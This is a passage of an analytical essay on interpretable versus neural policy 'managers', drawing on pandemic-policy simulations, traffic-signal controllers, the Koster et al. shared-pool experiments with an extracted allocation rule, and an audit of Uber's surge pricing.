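The learned weights mostly make sense. States become stricter as more people are infected or still susceptible, and they relax as more people recover or get vaccinated. Surprisingly, the policy also leans strongly towards relaxing as time passes, however the epidemic is going. Trott and colleagues point out that the date is a less meaningful reason than infections or unemployment, and that a practitioner might want to reduce or remove its influence. In a late wave of infections, a policy with this weight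 would be too quick to reopen. They found the problem by looking at a chart of the weights. With a neural network, someone would have had to suspect that the date mattered and then test for it.

To make the simulation realistic, the researchers fitted it to 2020 data on each state's restrictions, federal payments, COVID-19 deaths and unemployment. They checked its forecasts against the first four months of 2021. The forecasts captured 54 per cent of the variance in unemployment but only 35 per cent in deaths.

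As a baseline, Trott and colleagues ran the real policies of the period through the same simulation. They measured welfare as a weighted sum of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index. Under the learned policies, welfare was 4.7 per cent higher nationally and higher for 33 of the 51 state-level governments. The learned policies were stricter at the start and relaxed sooner, which led to considerably fewer deaths but higher unemployment on average. The federal government paid out 35 billion dollars instead of 630 billion. This partly explains why the states benefited less, since a state gains from any federal money it receives.

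These gains are probably overstated, because the policies were trained in a simulation built on what people learned during 2020, which no governor knew in March of that year. The study has no neural planner for comparison, so it doesn't show how much performance, if any, is lost by requiring readable rules. The researchers don't endorse using these policies in the real world.

Another problem with citing the study in favour of readable managers is that the weights it publishes are those of the states, which are the managed agents. The federal policy has a similar form, but it receives about ten kinds of data for each of 51 governments and chooses among 20 levels of payment. If it has one weight for each combination of input and level, it has around 10,000 weights. Each has the same precise meaning as before, but a policy of this size is too large to read even though it belongs to a readable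 class, because hardly anyone could go through all the weights and come away with an idea of what the manager does.

### Traffic lights

The idea has been around longer in traffic engineering. A traffic-light controller manages drivers by forbidding some movements and allowing others, and neural controllers have done well in simulations. But road authorities are liable for what happens at a junction, so they hesitate to install controllers they can't inspect.

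Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2019), in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, define what such an authority might accept. Their controller scores every set of movements that can safely have a green light together and gives the green to the set with the highest score. They call the scoring function regulatable if each measurement can push a score in only one direction. For example, if more queued cars on an approach raise a score in one situation, they can't lower it in another. The definition would allow a perverse rule in which longer queues always lower the score, but an inspector could spot that from the sign of a weight.

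The function uses six measurements for each movement, such as the number of stopped cars, their waiting time and the speed of approaching traffic. It multiplies each by a weight, raises it to a power and adds up the results. Another factor accounts for the time lost when the lights change. In one example from the study, the westbound side keeps its green with a score of 22.5, against 19.3 for the eastbound side, where cars are queuing to turn left. The weights show that the main reason is the speed of approaching westbound cars. If the eastbound turning lane is too short for its queue, an engineer can raise the weight on that queue without changing anything else.

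Ault and colleagues tested this on a simulated copy of a busy junction in Murray, Utah, with traffic counts from three days in 2019. The function had 352 numbers to learn there, so it can be read piece by piece but not at a glance. Training it directly with ordinary reinforcement learning failed to produce a reasonable policy, so they trained a neural network alongside it to guide its training. The readable function controls the lights from the first day, the network learns from the results which choices work well, and the function adjusts its weights to match the choices the network would have made.

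Trained this way, the readable controller reduced delay by up to 19.4 per cent compared with a standard controller that reacts to sensors, but the neural controller did better. When the researchers tuned the same function with a slower search method, it became competitive with the neural controller and achieved up to 30 per cent less delay than the standard one. The search needed more than 4,000 simulated days of traffic before its results were stable, and some of the weights it tried were terrible. So the readable form was good enough for this junction, and the difficulty was finding the right weights. This fits Rudin's concession that interpretable models often take more computation and expertise to build.

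That was the position around 2020, and more recent work has produced shorter formulas with better results. Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, build formulas symbol by symbol from eight traffic measurements and simple operations like multiplication. They run each one in a simulator and steer the search towards formulas with low average travel times. One formula they found for a junction in Hangzhou, China, is

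priority = L × D²

where L is how full the incoming lane is, and D is the number of cars close enough to get through on one green light, as a share of all vehicles at the junction. The controller adds up the priorities of the movements that share a green light and picks the largest total. An earlier method by the same three researchers, *GPLight+* (2025), finds formulas through genetic programming, which mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best.

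The newer studies report average travel time instead of delay. The table gives average travel time in seconds for three of the six road networks that Liao and colleagues tested. MaxPressure is a well-known hand-written rule, and TinyLight was the best neural controller on these three networks.

| Road network | MaxPressure | TinyLight (neural) | *GPLight+* (readable) | SymLight (readable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
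| Hangzhou, first junction | 121 | 103 | 92 | 90 |
| Hangzhou, second junction | 139 | 121 | 119 | 119 |
| Los Angeles, 16 junctions | 588 | 490 | does not apply | 410 |

Liao and colleagues report that SymLight had the lowest travel times on all six networks. Other readable controllers were less consistent. In Manhattan, for example, the travel time was 197 seconds with the readable controller GPLight+ and 196 with the neural controller MPLight. The comparison also isn't quite fair to the neural controllers, because SymLight's search optimises travel time directly, while most of them train on a stand-in such as queue length. Some of SymLight's advantage may therefore come from its objective rather than its short formula.

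Short formulas also seem to transfer better to new settings. When controllers trained at the second Hangzhou junction were run in Atlanta, SymLight needed 240 seconds and MPLight needed 328. MaxPressure, which had no training, needed 261. For an operator who plans to use a manager on agents it hasn't trained on, this should matter more than saving a few seconds in the setting where the manager was trained.

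The most recent study is less favourable. In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from five trained neural controllers and look for a readable formula to replace each one. A language model proposes formulas, and a review step sends back any that break basic principles, for instance by giving a road into the junction lower priority when more cars arrive on it. The search then scores the remaining formulas, giving equal weight to travel time and to how often they agree with the neural controller.

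In tests on 35 traffic scenarios per controller, the formulas gave average travel times about 12 per cent shorter than two of the neural controllers (CoLight and FRAP) and about the same as MPLight. But their times were 8 per cent longer than TinyLight's and 18 per cent longer than those of the original version of EcoLight, which only decides whether to keep the present light or switch to the next. Results also varied a lot between scenarios. The formula did at least as well as CoLight in only 17 of the 35, so its better average must come from large improvements in some scenarios.

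The EcoLight result is relevant to Rudin's argument. The formula matched EcoLight's decisions 84 per cent of the time, the highest agreement in the study, but produced much worse traffic because the errors accumulated. When Xie and colleagues selected formulas for agreement alone, travel times were on average 14 per cent longer than under the neural controllers. Selecting for travel time alone made travel times 13 per cent shorter than under those controllers. For finding a readable manager that works well, selecting for the outcome appears to be better than selecting for agreement with a black box.

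One of their formulas also shows how readable rules could help the people who use a junction. At a third junction in Hangzhou, travel time was 84 seconds under the formula, 86 under the neural controller it replaced, and 104 under MaxPressure. The formula gives each of the four possible green lights a fixed bonus or penalty, from 0.42 for the first two to −0.34 for the last. Drivers who need the last one start 0.76 points behind those who need the first two. There may be a good reason for this, such as the junction's layout, but those drivers or their city council could ask about the specific number.

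All of these results come from simulators. Liao and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of North American junctions with traffic lights use adaptive control of any kind. Readable formulas might help raise that share, since many fit on the cheap chips already in signal boxes.

### Effects that nobody foresaw

A critic can still object that people can read a rule without knowing what it will do. The excluding manager's 80-offer rule from the ride-hailing example is readable, but its text doesn't include its worst effect, permanent exclusion. The tax schedules of Zheng and colleagues were also readable, but they had effects that no reader could have found in them. A higher rate for the richest agent lowered the incomes of the poorest through the market for wood and stone, and high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

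The Hangzhou formula, L × D², has a similar effect. If one car is waiting on a side street while two cars approach on the main road, in a lane of the same size, both L and D are twice as large for the main road, so its priority is eight times as high. The driver on the side street has to wait until the main road is almost empty, which could take a very long time during rush hour. That wait would barely change an average over thousands of trips, so the search hardly penalized formulas that cause it.

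Supporters of readable managers can reply that this example supports their case, because one line of arithmetic was enough to find the problem and the formula shows what is missing. None of the eight measurements available to SymLight records how long anyone has waited, so no formula of this type could let the driver through for having waited long enough. The controller of Ault and colleagues does measure waiting time, so adding that measurement is an obvious repair. Similarly, anyone who reads the 80-offer rule can ask what happens to a driver who gets no more offers. With a neural network, people would probably discover such effects only after somebody had suffered from them, and they still wouldn't know what to change.

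This reply works for effects that follow from the rule by simple reasoning. It is weaker for effects that depend on other agents' choices, as in the wood market, because those agents' policies remain unknown. Even then, investigators who can read the rule know what the manager did and why, so when something unexpected happens, they can concentrate on how the agents responded.

People can also combine reading the rules with simulation. Trott and colleagues varied how strongly infections and unemployment respond to restrictions, to imitate errors in their model. The learned policies kept their advantage over the real policies in most of these variations and lost it only when both responses were far from the original estimates. This is useful evidence, but the test doesn't depend on readable weights and would also work on a neural network.

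A more serious limit is the kind of input a manager receives. Tax brackets, case counts and queue lengths are meaningful quantities before any training starts, and Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to inputs of this kind. An orchestrator mostly receives text from language-model agents. To give it a readable rule, engineers would have to turn that text into a short list of quantities, such as how confident an agent is or whether two agents disagree. If another neural network did the conversion, it would be hard to tell how the inputs were produced, even though the rule itself would be easy to read.

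## The case for extracting a simple rule from a trained manager

Engineers who train a readable manager have to choose its form before they know what a good policy looks like. The traffic formulas, for instance, couldn't take waiting time into account because it wasn't on the list of measurements. Some researchers therefore first train an unrestricted neural network to find a good policy, then study that policy and write down a simple rule that does the same job. They then use the rule instead of the network.

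Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes doesn't apply to this plan, because the rule serves as the manager and the network was only a research tool. The plan could be useful in many fields, since *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that uses such networks to design auctions and tax policies, among other things.

In the best-developed example, people studied the network and worked out the rule themselves. Xie and colleagues found their traffic formulas in a similar way, except that a program searched for each one.

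### The shared-pool game

That example is the four-player shared-pool game, and Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, give the final account of it. If the pool holds R units, the manager offers player i the amount eᵢ, and the player returns cᵢ, the next pool is

R′ = min(200, R − Σeᵢ + 1.4 Σcᵢ)

A screenshot in the 2024 version shows how quickly this can go wrong. The manager offers each of the four players 50 units. Two players keep everything, one returns 14 and one returns 28. The 42 returned units grow to 58.8, so the pool has shrunk by about 70 per cent in one round. The two players who caused the loss have earned the most.

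To keep the pool steady when the manager hands out all of it, players must return 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71 per cent. Everyone can then keep 29 per cent for as long as the game lasts. The game lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know that. Their bonus depended on what they had kept up to a randomly chosen round, which gave them little reason to wait until the end to start keeping more.

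As rivals for the neural manager, the researchers wrote a family of simple rules:

eᵢ = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ/Σc

Here cᵢ is what player i returned in the previous round, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w = 1 everyone gets an equal share, and with w = 0 the shares are proportional to those returns.

Both extremes have a weakness. Under equal shares, a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 units to the pool and gets a quarter of that back in the next round, or 0.35 units, so a selfish player loses by returning anything. Under proportional shares, the whole pool is paid out every round, so the next pool is 1.4 Σc as long as it stays below 200. Player i's share is then 1.4 cᵢ, which is their own return plus its growth, so the common pool works like four private savings accounts. In the screenshot game, the proportional rule would next offer 19.6 and 39.2 units to the two players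 who returned something. The other two would receive nothing, so they would have nothing to return and would be out for good.

### Training on imitation players

Koster and colleagues used imitation players in training, which they call clones. The clones learned from 537 recorded games, 234 of them played under an early version of the manager. Each clone is a neural network with memory, and it receives what a player saw on the screen: the four offers, everyone's previous returns, and the size of the pool. It predicts what fraction of the offer the player will return, to the nearest tenth, and the program draws a random value within that tenth. The researchers kept four clones that earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little under random offers. The selection therefore depended partly on how the clones responded to a manager, not only on how well they predicted people.

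The neural manager receives the previous offers, the previous returns and the size of the pool. It outputs five fractions of the pool, one for each player and one to hold back. Some facts about its policy hold by construction and need no interpretation. If two players swap places, their offers swap too, so the manager can't favour a player because of their number. The opening offers are always equal, and the same history always leads to the same offers.

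In Experiment 1, 160 groups of four people played the game, 40 groups under each of four managers. The table gives inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and close to 1 if one person earns nearly everything.

| Manager | Games that lasted 40 rounds | All four players still receiving offers | Inequality of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (w = 1) | 5% | In all of these games | About 0.1 |
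| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | In all of these games | About 0.1 |
| Proportional shares (w = 0) | 60% | In none of them | Just under 0.4 |
| Neural manager | 65% | In more than half of them | Just over 0.2 |

The low inequality under equal and mixed shares doesn't count in their favour, because most of those games collapsed and everyone earned little. Players earned about 150 per cent more in total under the neural manager than under proportional shares, the best of the hand-written rules. In longer simulations, the clones kept the pool going for an average of 271 rounds under the neural manager, 105 under proportional shares and 32 under equal shares, although the number varied greatly between games.

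### How the researchers read the neural manager

Some of the same researchers had made an earlier manager easier to interpret by withholding information from it. In the investment game in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), one player received 10 coins per round and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players could pay coins into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the manager divided it. The manager was trained to win the votes of imitation players.

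The researchers gave this manager no memory, so its policy fits on a single chart. One axis shows the share of their coins that the richest player paid in, the other shows the share that the other three paid in, and colour shows how much of the fund the richest player gets back. The manager rewards people for what they pay in relative to what they had, and gives almost nothing to anyone who pays in less than about half. In a vote, 66 per cent of players preferred this manager to equal shares. The researchers also trained 61 people as referees to do the manager's job, and drew the same chart for them. The referees' payouts depended less on what players had contributed, and 62 per cent of voters preferred the neural manager to the referees.

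*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a different manager's strategy in words. The manager recommended which group members should form or break connections with each other. By the end of the game, 77.7 per cent of choices were cooperative, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups with fixed connections. The manager took a conciliatory approach, moving defectors into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods, whereas earlier strategies had kept them away from cooperators. With a description like this, people know what to expect, but they would have to turn it into a formula before they could check it case by case.

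The shared-pool manager has a memory, so no single chart can show its policy. Koster and colleagues instead asked several narrow questions about it.

To test whether the size of the pool affects the neural manager's offers, Koster and colleagues calculated how unequal the four offers were in each round and plotted this against the pool. Proportional offers were typically very unequal, while the neural manager's offers became more equal as the pool filled up. But a full pool usually means that players have been returning a lot, and the manager might have been responding to that instead. To separate the two, the researchers gave the manager false readings of the pool, from 0.1 to 6 times the true value. At a tenth of the true value, its offers were about as unequal as proportional ones, so it does respond to the pool. The highest readings are less informative because they can exceed 200 units,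 which the manager never encountered in training.

To measure how long exclusions last, the researchers counted the consecutive rounds in which a player's offer was below one unit. Exclusion was permanent under proportional shares but brief under the neural manager. The researchers compare the neural manager's behavior to "generous tit-for-tat", a successful strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that punishes defection but soon forgives it.

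The researchers used regressions to relate each offer to what the player returned in every round from four rounds earlier to four rounds later. For proportional shares, only the previous round had a notable weight, which is correct, so the method can recover a known rule. The researchers inferred that the neural manager was coaxing players from the large weight on the round in which the offer was made, but this is weaker evidence than the false readings. Players can't return more than they received, so large offers will tend to go with large returns even if the manager isn't trying to coax anyone. Testing for coaxing would require varying the offers at random and seeing what the players did.

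They also trained a version of the manager without a memory, which performed almost as well. Most of the manager's success therefore probably doesn't depend on the distant past, which makes it more plausible that a short rule could replace it.

### The extracted rule

The rule that came out of this work keeps the earlier formula but lets the weight on equal shares depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)ᵏ

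The researchers tried about a hundred values of k on the clones and kept 22, which gave the highest total earnings. They did not choose k to match the neural manager's offers. They acknowledge that a different function of the pool might work as well.

Suppose the pool holds 180 units and the players' last returns were in the proportion 30 : 20 : 10 : 0. (The formula only uses the proportions.)

1. The weight on equal shares is w = (180/200)²² = 0.9²², or about 0.10.
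2. The equal part gives everyone 0.098 × 180/4, or about 4.4 units.
3. The remaining 162.3 units are for the proportional part, which gives the players 81.1, 54.1, 27.0 and 0 units.
4. The offers are therefore about 86, 59, 31 and 4 units.

With the same proportions, other pools lead to quite different offers.

| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost 0 | 50, 33, 17, 0 |
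| 160 | 0.01 | 80, 53, 27, 0.3 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 86, 59, 31, 4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 80, 58, 37, 15 |
| 200 | 1 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |

The exponent is so high because simulations with the clones showed that it's better to let the pool recover before making a substantial offer to players who come back. With an exponent of 1, a player who had returned nothing would already get an offer when the pool was at 40 units, but only of 2 units, which is too little to take a real part in the game.

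A rule this short also lets us work out consequences that might take many games to observe. Players can only return whole units, so a player offered less than one unit is excluded. A player who returned nothing is offered R/4 × (R/200)²² units, which reaches one unit when the pool is at about 169. In the screenshot game, the two players who kept everything would be excluded with the pool at 58.8. If the other two then returned everything they received, the pool would grow to 82, 115, 161 and finally 200, and the first two would be excluded for four rounds.

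But the excluded players can't do anything to speed this up. If the other two each keep 29 per cent, the sustainable amount, the pool stays at 58.8 and the exclusion never ends. So the rule has a trap similar to the excluding manager's in the ride-hailing example. Most exclusions under the rule were short, so the remaining players usually refilled the pool. Still, anyone who wanted to use the rule on people's livelihoods could find this problem with simple arithmetic and add, say, a limit of five rounds, while finding the same problem in the neural manager would take a search through simulated games.

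### The rule against the neural manager

Experiment 2 compared proportional shares, the extracted rule and the neural manager, using 40 new groups of people for each. The rule and the neural manager both led to higher total earnings than proportional shares and kept more players in the game. They did not differ significantly from each other in earnings, but earnings were more equal under the rule. The clones had predicted this, although their training data included no games under the rule.

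This is good evidence that the rule works, but weaker evidence that it works exactly as well as the neural manager, because comparing 40 groups with 40 can easily miss a modest difference. In a later comparison with 80 groups under each, a retrained neural manager earned somewhat more than the rule, though players preferred the rule.

The players also received different instructions. Those under the rule read that the manager would give flowers to everyone when the field was full and would otherwise favour those who had reinvested the most. Those under the neural manager read only that it wanted all players to make as much money as possible. The experiment therefore compared a rule that players understood with a network that they didn't. That is a fair test of the whole plan, since the reason for extracting the rule is to be able to explain it. But it doesn't show how the two policies would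 compare if players knew equally little about both.

### Many pools at once

The shared-pool rule covers four players and one pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* applies the same method to a simulation of 50 agents, where each agent shares a pool with its neighbours. An agent with d neighbours takes part in d + 1 pools, its own and theirs. If it cooperates, it contributes d + 1 units plus half of whatever it owns beyond that, spread evenly over the pools. If it defects, it contributes nothing. An agent that owns fewer than d + 1 units can't cooperate, a situation the study calls a poverty trap.

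The contributions grow by 50 per cent, up to a limit, and the manager divides each pool among its members. In every round, each agent compares its gain with that of a random neighbour and may copy the neighbour's strategy. The probability of copying is 73 per cent if the neighbour gained one unit more and 27 per cent if it gained one unit less.

Equal shares drove both cooperation and wealth to almost nothing. Under proportional shares, about half the agents cooperated, but inequality was high, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The neural manager did much better. In networks where a few hubs have many neighbours, nearly all agents were cooperating after 200 rounds, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. The manager's reward was the agents' average wealth, with no term for cooperation or equality.

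To interpret this manager, the researchers set one input at a time to zero and measured how much the allocation changed. In networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the agents' wealth mattered most, while their contributions, the size of the pool and the number of neighbours mattered less. In a follow-up test, the researchers multiplied one agent's wealth in the manager's input by different factors, and the inequality of the manager's allocations changed accordingly.

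Setting an input to zero can be misleading, though. Agents with no wealth can't contribute, so whenever the test set a contributor's wealth to zero, it gave the manager an input that never occurs in the simulation. A large reaction to such an input doesn't necessarily reveal much about the manager's normal behaviour.

The researchers then approximated each allocation as a mixture of three simple ones: equal shares, shares proportional to contributions, and giving everything to the agent at the centre of the pool. Their first extracted rule, M1, has a separate set of three weights for each of 14 levels of average wealth among the pool's members. The second, M2, also depends on the central agent's number of neighbours. It has three weights for each of 46 combinations of wealth and number of neighbours, or 138 in total. The table gives a few of them.

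| Rule | Neighbours of the central agent | Average wealth | Equal | Proportional | Central agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| M2 | 2 | 163 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| M2 | 3 | 298 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| M2 | 7–19 | 387 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Members of very poor pools get some protection whether or not they contributed. Agents on the edge of the network sometimes keep a large part of their own pool. Hubs have to share more equally with their neighbours when resources are plentiful. Between these cases, what agents receive mostly matches what they contributed.

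Contributions hardly mattered in the zero test, even though the extracted rules mostly allocate in proportion to them. This may be because a cooperating agent's contribution follows from its wealth and its number of neighbours. The neural manager could therefore calculate proportional shares largely from wealth, whereas M1 uses the contributions themselves. The two would then make similar allocations from different inputs, and their allocations might differ if someone changed how much agents with a given wealth contribute.

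Unlike Koster and colleagues, the researchers measured fidelity directly, as the average difference between an agent's share of a pool under the neural manager and its share under the rule. For M1 the difference was 0.007, which is small compared with the average share of 0.2 when five agents share a pool. But for the poorest pools it was 0.07, about a third of the average share. M1 is therefore least accurate about the agents closest to the poverty trap, for whom a mistake matters most. M2 had an average difference of 0.013 and was least accurate about agents with only two neighbours.

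The rules and the neural manager were also tested on networks that the neural manager hadn't encountered in training, over 20,000 rounds instead of 200. The neural manager's results got worse over time on two of the four types of network. M1 worked well only on networks where all agents had the same number of neighbours. M2 kept cooperation and wealth high on all four types, with inequality about as low as if every agent had always cooperated and every pool had been shared equally. These results come from simulations in which the agents followed a fixed formula, so it's still unclear how people would respond to M2.

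### How much of the rule was there already

The 2026 study supports the earlier one, but the evidence is not fully independent, because its manager was trained partly to imitate the earlier study's rule. Another team trained a different neural manager in a different game, and its policy was again a mixture of equal and proportional shares that depends on how much there is to share. Early mistakes can wipe out cooperation for the rest of a game, so the researchers used hand-written rules as "teachers". These rules managed some of the training games, and the training algorithm penalised the neural manager for departing from them. One teacher was Koster and colleagues' extracted rule, with an exponent of 13 instead of 22.

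The researchers tested how important the teachers were by training the manager eight times in each of four ways. They counted a run as successful if more than 90 per cent of agents cooperated at the end.

| Teachers | Imitation penalty | Successful runs | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 of 8 | 5% |
| Equal, proportional and Koster's rule | No | 0 of 8 | 24% |
| Equal and proportional | Yes | 0 of 8 | 61% |
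| Equal, proportional and Koster's rule | Yes | 7 of 8 | 94% |

The neural manager learned a good policy only when it began by imitating a set of rules that included Koster's. If researchers study that manager and find a mixture of equal and proportional shares, they may partly be rediscovering the rules it imitated. This is more likely because two of the three components they fitted are also among those rules.

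The researchers reply that the imitation penalty fell to zero halfway through training, so training could then move the manager away from what it had copied. They concede that M1 resembles Koster's rule, but point out that M2 depends on the number of neighbours, which none of the teachers used. This is a good reply for M2's treatment of hubs and of agents on the edge, but it doesn't show that the manager would have arrived at the basic mixture without imitation, because training can settle near the policy where it started.

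The weights provide some evidence that the manager learned something new. Koster's rule shares equally when the pool is full and proportionally when it's low. M1 does nearly the opposite, putting the most weight on equal shares when the agents are poorest. But this is also where M1 fits the neural manager worst, so we should be cautious about interpreting the weights there. I think the evidence supports the study on only one point, that the adjustments for an agent's position are new. The mixture underneath them is probably inherited, so the study shouldn't count as an independent discovery of it.

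### What matching results prove about matching rules

In Experiment 2, the extracted rule and the neural manager produced similar earnings, a similar relationship between the pool and the inequality of offers, and mostly short exclusions. But Koster and colleagues found that the two differed in how much players had returned just before being excluded. The neural manager sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount.

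The extracted rule never does this. When the pool is low, it offers each player about 1.4 times what they last returned, and when the pool is nearly full, it also gives everyone a substantial equal share. Anyone who returned at least one unit is therefore offered more than one. If a player returned 20 units, got nothing in the next round and asked the operator why, an answer based on the extracted rule would be wrong, even though the rule reproduces the neural manager's average results almost perfectly.

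Showing that a surrogate matches a manager requires comparing both their decisions and their results. Similar results are weak evidence of similar rules, since even the rotating and the excluding manager had identical totals. Comparing decisions alone isn't enough either, because Xie and colleagues found with their formula for EcoLight that similar decisions don't guarantee similar results.

Even a direct measure of fidelity applies only to the situations in which it was taken. The 2026 study compared M1 and M2 with the neural manager in situations that came up while the neural manager was in charge. When a rule is in charge instead, its small deviations change what the agents do next, which can lead to situations the comparison never covered. Such deviations can help, as M2's success on new networks shows. But if M2 did better than the neural manager there, it must have made different decisions,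 so it doesn't accurately describe the neural manager on those networks.

How much the rule's fidelity to the network matters depends on how the operator uses the rule. If the rule replaces the network, fidelity is unimportant. The rule only has to work and treat people acceptably, and researchers can test that directly, as Koster and colleagues did with real players. The strongest version of the plan is to use the network for ideas and then judge the rule on its own merits.

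If the network still makes the decisions and the operator publishes the rule as an explanation, Rudin's objection fully applies. A platform could, for example, base the Platform Work Directive's list of main parameters on an extracted rule that is wrong about exactly the workers who have reason to complain. A regulator who receives such a rule should therefore first ask whether the platform uses it to make decisions. If it doesn't, she needs to know how often the rule's decisions differ from the manager's, and for which workers.

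Critics of the plan can also ask whether the neural manager was necessary. Once the researchers had the idea that the weight on equal shares should depend on the size of the pool, they found the exponent by trying about a hundred values on the clones. Someone who already had the idea could have skipped the neural manager. But the researchers' own hand-written rules ignored the size of the pool, and they came to include it by studying the neural manager. A search for short formulas, like the one behind SymLight, might have found the same rule if the size of the pool had been among its inputs. Koster and colleagues have published their recorded games, so other researchers could train clones on them and try such a search.

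## The case for inferring the manager from its interventions and their effects

Koster and colleagues could give their shared-pool manager false readings of the pool because they had built it. Drivers, journalists and regulators rarely have that kind of access. Operators keep their networks secret, and the European and Californian laws mostly entitle workers to notices and explanations, not to the network itself. Some researchers therefore record what a manager does and what happens next, and infer its policy from that.

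Supporters of this approach can argue that it has advantages over inspecting the manager's internals. Even a perfect understanding of Uber's value network, for example, wouldn't reveal what the matching system does with the network's estimates. A record of the trip offers reflects the whole process, including any bugs. The approach also works the same way for hand-written rules and neural networks, which helps outsiders, who often don't know which one a manager uses.

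How much an observer can infer about the manager depends on what she can see. A log of situations and interventions may be enough to recover the manager's rule for intervening. If she also knows how the agents respond, she can ask which aim would make that rule a good one. If she sees only the agents' actions, she has to infer the incentives behind them.

### Recovering a rule from a log

Suppose an observer has a log that lists each situation sₜ together with the manager's intervention bₜ. Recovering the rule is then a prediction problem. She picks a class of candidate rules and searches it for the rule π̂ with the smallest total error,

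Σₜ error(π̂(sₜ), bₜ)

If the candidates are weighted sums, this is a regression, and she can read the weights. If they are neural networks, it is imitation learning, the method used to make the imitation players in the shared-pool game. A network usually fits better, but then she has a second network to interpret.

The trouble with a log is that the manager's inputs tend to move together. Suppose a platform gives every driver a priority score b, and an auditor knows each driver's acceptance rate x₁ and share of night work x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform uses only the acceptance rate, so b = x₁. But in this city the drivers who decline many offers are the ones who avoid nights, and x₂ happens to equal x₁ in every record. Then

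b = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

fits the log perfectly for any value of w. With w = 1 the platform ignores night work, and with w = 0 it looks at nothing else. A driver who can't work at night would very much like to know which is true, because only in the first case can she improve her score by accepting more daytime trips.

Real inputs are rarely this closely tied, but even a partial link makes the estimated weights less precise. In a regression with two inputs, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.95, the auditor needs about ten times as many records for the same precision, and at 0.99 about fifty times.

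She avoids this problem if she can set the inputs herself, for instance through test accounts, and chooses them at random. Random inputs are uncorrelated on average and have no systematic link to anything else the manager may respond to, such as the weather or a customer rating she doesn't know about. These hidden inputs therefore add noise to her estimates but don't bias them. She can also try situations that the log hardly contains, like a driver who returns after a month away.

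This approach is limited because an operator who recognises the test accounts could treat them differently, and because auditors cannot set the number of cars in a city.

### Forty-three phones

The best-known audit of a ride-hailing platform, *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2015), ran into that last limit. It studied surge pricing, in which Uber raised fares by a multiplier at busy times. Uber had not published how it calculated the multiplier, and the system may not have involved any learning. Uber's patent application listed supply, demand, weather and traffic as possible inputs.

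The researchers opened 43 passenger accounts and wrote a script that imitated Uber's app. Every five seconds, each simulated phone reported a location and received data on the eight nearest cars, the expected wait and the current price multiplier. In April 2015 they covered midtown Manhattan for two weeks, then downtown San Francisco for two more, and collected over nine million responses in each city.

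Before that, they had checked whether the measurements were reliable. They put all 43 phones in one spot for an hour, and every phone received the same answers. In residential streets at four in the morning the multiplier stayed at 1, so the phones' own requests for information didn't seem to push up prices. To test whether they would miss cars, they replayed records of New York's 2013 taxi rides in a simulator that also showed only the eight nearest cars. They treated a taxi's disappearance from the map as a sign that it had picked someone up. Their method found 97 per cent of the taxis and 95 per cent of these disappearances.

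Some parts of the rule were very clear. The multiplier changed at five-minute intervals. Each city was divided into areas with one multiplier each, and the odd shapes of these areas suggest that somebody drew them by hand. About 10 to 20 per cent of the time, passengers around Times Square could have found a lower multiplier by walking to the next area.

The audit did not recover the formula itself. The multiplier tended to rise when waits grew longer and when the gap between supply and demand shrank. But when Chen and colleagues used these quantities and the current multiplier to predict the next one, their regressions had an R² of only 0.37 to 0.57. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) They suspect that Uber used data they didn't have, or that the prices were noisy. Their regressions also assumed a weighted sum, which may be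 the wrong form for the rule. Still, it's telling that the audit worked best for the input the researchers controlled, a phone's location, and worst for those they could only observe. For example, their measure of demand couldn't distinguish a car that had found a passenger from one whose driver had gone home.

The audit's most persuasive result came by accident. From April 2015, individual phones sometimes received the previous interval's multiplier for 20 to 30 seconds. The researchers told Uber, whose engineers found a bug that sent outdated prices to random customers. Reading the entire pricing formula would not have revealed the bug, because the formula wasn't at fault.

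Chen and colleagues did not see the drivers' app because they would have had to sign an agreement not to collect data from it. Uber's terms of service also prevent them from publishing their data, although researchers at well-known institutions can ask for part of it. This makes the audit harder to check than it should be.

### What higher prices did

The same data offer some evidence about the effects of surge pricing. Chen and colleagues compared periods when one area's multiplier was at least 0.2 above its neighbours' with periods when all areas had the same multiplier. Slightly more new cars appeared in the expensive area. More of the cars already there stayed without a passenger, and in five of six areas more of them drove away. The researchers concluded that surge pricing attracted a few drivers and put off many passengers.

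This comparison is weak because Uber raised prices when cars were scarce, so expensive periods differed from cheap ones in more than price. A traffic jam, for instance, could both cause a surge and keep drivers from reaching the area. The same problem affects nearly every manager. To measure an intervention's effect, we need cases in which the intervention changed for a reason unrelated to the situation.

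A breakdown sometimes provides a natural experiment. The blog post *Uber's surge pricing works* (2015) describes a study by Hall and colleagues of the area around Madison Square Garden in New York. On New Year's Eve 2014, a software fault unrelated to demand for rides switched surge pricing off for 26 minutes. Using data from that night and the night of a sold-out concert, the study found that surge pricing reduced requests and brought out more drivers. However, two unusual nights are weak evidence of how surge pricing works on ordinary ones.

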